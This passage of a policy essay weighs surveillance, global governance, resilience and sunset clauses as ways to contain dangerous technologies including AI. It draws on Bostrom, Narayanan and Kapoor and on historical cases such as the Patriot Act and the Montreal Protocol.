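The first step is the hypothesis itself, including its exception for a world that has left those conditions. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives Bostrom's threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

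Policing and global governance address different dangers. Policing matters most if one person could build the weapon. If one person in a million would use it, that is 8,000 people in a population of eight billion, and police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 80. Bostrom therefore imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with software to alert human officers to forbidden acts. Global governance matters most if the danger comes from states, for instance because each could destroy its rivals by striking first.

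Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and acknowledges that the powers needed to contain a dangerous technology could also support a tyranny. Although he was not calling for universal surveillance now, his argument implies that governments may need the capacity for it before they know whether anyone will ever invent a technology that destroys civilization by default, since there may be no time to build that capacity afterwards.

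### Critics of the remedy

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had argued in 2008 that a world government could make totalitarian rule permanent because it would have no freer and richer neighbours. The example of such neighbours weakened the confidence of past totalitarian rulers and gave their people a point of comparison.

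Surveillance might also convince some people that they live under a tyranny and turn them into the enemies it was meant to catch. A global authority would be a single point of failure, because whoever captured it would control the means of detecting resistance.

The two sides disagree about how likely devastation and tyranny are and how bad each would be. Suppose a global authority would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 percent to 2 percent but would have a 10 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. It would do more harm than good if the two outcomes were equally bad, but would be worth having if devastation were twice as bad. Nobody knows any of these figures, and small changes in them reverse the conclusion.

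The best reply to the critics is that most dangerous technologies can be contained without watching whole populations. Nuclear inspectors monitor uranium and DNA companies check orders for genes, both of which intrude much less than recording everyone's conversations. But this reply holds only while the technology has a choke point, such as a material or supplier that can be monitored. Bostrom's world of easy bombs has none, so his critics have to explain how people would survive there without his remedy.

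### Established companies and the missing "we"

Smaller controls also give power to someone, often to companies that already dominate a market. A $20 million safety assessment is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but it could use up all of a start-up's money. The inventors of Golden Rice, for example, partnered with the agricultural company Syngenta in 2000 partly because Syngenta knew how to prepare applications for genetically modified crops.

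Established companies can also influence how people think about the danger. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that politicians and journalists have let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. On this view, warnings from insiders make the companies look impressive, because they imply that only geniuses could build a technology that could end humanity. A government that believes only the developers understand the danger is also likely to let them write the rules.

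A rule can be right even if a company gains from it. DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, but the ban still protected the ozone layer. Lawmakers can also limit the most expensive requirements to the largest developers, as California did in its AI law, though this leaves a gap if a small company can do great harm. Lawmakers should be most suspicious of rules that a competent newcomer could not afford to follow or that the largest companies drafted.

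In their review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs ask who would be in charge. They point out that Suleyman keeps writing about what "we" must do, but uses the word at different times to mean himself and his co-author, AI researchers, scientists in general, the West and all humanity. Suleyman admits in the book that "there is no functional 'we' here" and proposes building one through popular movements. Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that the European Union or the United States could serve as a model for the whole world, and ask whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere.

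They also object to his comparison of AI safety with the Apollo programme. Reaching the moon was difficult, but everyone could agree on whether the astronauts had landed. People disagree about what safe AI would be, so a government can't simply hand the task to engineers.

The Montreal Protocol is a partial answer to the question of who "we" are. Votes to tighten its limits need a majority among the poorer countries as well as the richer ones. The two groups also have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs its fund. The members had to agree only on who could decide about a particular group of chemicals, not on a general view of technology. An AI agreement could copy these voting rules, but the leading AI states would first have to accept that others could outvote them.

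### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this effort in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have effects as profound as electricity's, but to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, by which they mean making a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to cause harm and reducing the severity of any harm that occurs.

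Critics of nonproliferation argue that it would be hard to enforce. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, criminals can ignore licences, and training is getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep the technology in a few hands. Critics also argue that nonproliferation would make societies more fragile. If many products depend on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only a few companies' employees would have enough access to study the models' safety. If a model then leaked, a society that had relied on restricting access would have few other defences.

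Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary enormously because there is no record of similar events to base them on.

They sort the alternatives into four groups:

- **General strength**, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
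- **Capacity to respond**, including technical staff in government and research on risks.
- **Specific defences**, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Wider distribution of power**, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They think the first three are useful whatever happens to AI. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend it cautiously, while staying ready to change course.

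In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could give defenders an advantage if governments pay to protect places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. Software testing supports their view. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools to repair software, and their deeper access to their own systems gave them an advantage.

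For biological threats, however, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures control access, so they count as containment under the broad definition. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to put the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict the materials for an attack than the general-purpose software that might help someone plan it.

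They have revised parts of their position. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said they should have made clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. In their May 2026 essay, they accepted that restricting advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. In September 2026, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, they wrote in the newsletter's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that new evidence had changed their views on AI safety. In the same piece, they called for companies to be liable for their agents' actions and for standards on how companies govern themselves.

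### Harms that a society cannot absorb

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but not their account of safety. Their May essay responds to his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). They say he thinks that AI is unusual because it can gain dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that this can justify stopping companies from releasing a product.

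Resilience depends on having time to respond and something left to repair. A hospital can restore its files from backups, but it can't bring back people killed by an engineered pandemic. Scientists had the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but mass vaccination didn't begin until December, and even that was exceptionally fast. A worse virus could kill most of its victims in less time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects.

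They also admit that American governments have been poor at building resilience, which needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies. If governments don't do this work, even a few months of restricted access could matter. Suppose hospitals need six months to repair a newly discovered weakness, but after three months criminals get a model that can exploit it. Keeping the model from them for another three months would prevent the attacks, but only if the hospitals used that time to finish the repairs.

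The case for resilience over restricting access would be stronger if open-weight models gained the abilities of restricted ones and damage from attacks did not rise, or if defenders usually repaired weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion, which is a small piece of evidence for resilience, though few hospitals have its expertise. The case for restricting access would be stronger if realistic trials showed that a model enabled untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work, especially where a defence was years away. Evidence that restrictions delayed determined attackers by years rather than weeks would also strengthen it.

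### Controls on the controllers

Narayanan and Kapoor propose three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. The more signs apply, the stronger the justification should be. They also ask supporters of such measures to say in advance where they would stop, because demands for power may grow with each new model.

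American surveillance law shows how several safeguards can work together. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to secretly collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A special court repeatedly approved this, but it met in secret and heard only the government's side. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, when the power was due for renewal.

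The expiry date achieved little while the programme was secret, but it forced Congress to vote once people knew about the programme. An authority that contains a technology should therefore publish its reasons, including the harm it expects, the evidence and any milder measure it rejected. If some details would help an attacker, a court should still see them and hear someone argue the other side.

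Expiry dates create a risk that a deadlocked parliament will let a necessary control lapse. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting expiry dates only on exceptional powers, such as searches without a warrant, and leaving the basic ban in place until they vote to remove it.

Dividing powers makes abuse harder. Nuclear inspectors, for example, can report a breach but can't punish a country on their own. Division also slows action and creates more chances for a veto, as when Russia used its veto to end the UN panel on North Korean sanctions. In an emergency, one official might need the power to shut down a laboratory or data centre at once. A law could make such an order lapse after two weeks unless a court confirmed it.

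Controls also need a way to end when the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared. The American rules on gene splicing allowed for this, and the NIH relaxed them as experience accumulated. American controls on encryption lasted longer than they should have, and it took court rulings and executive decisions to undo them. The programmer Phil Zimmermann spent about three years under criminal investigation after his encryption software spread abroad. An authority could avoid some of this by saying at the start what evidence would lead it to lift a control and reviewing that evidence on a fixed date.

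The Golden Rice case suggests two further rules. Regulators should have a deadline for each decision and publish an estimate of the benefits lost by waiting alongside the feared harm. They should also set a closing date for objections and reopen a case only for new evidence, so that opponents would gain less by repeating an old fear just before the decision.
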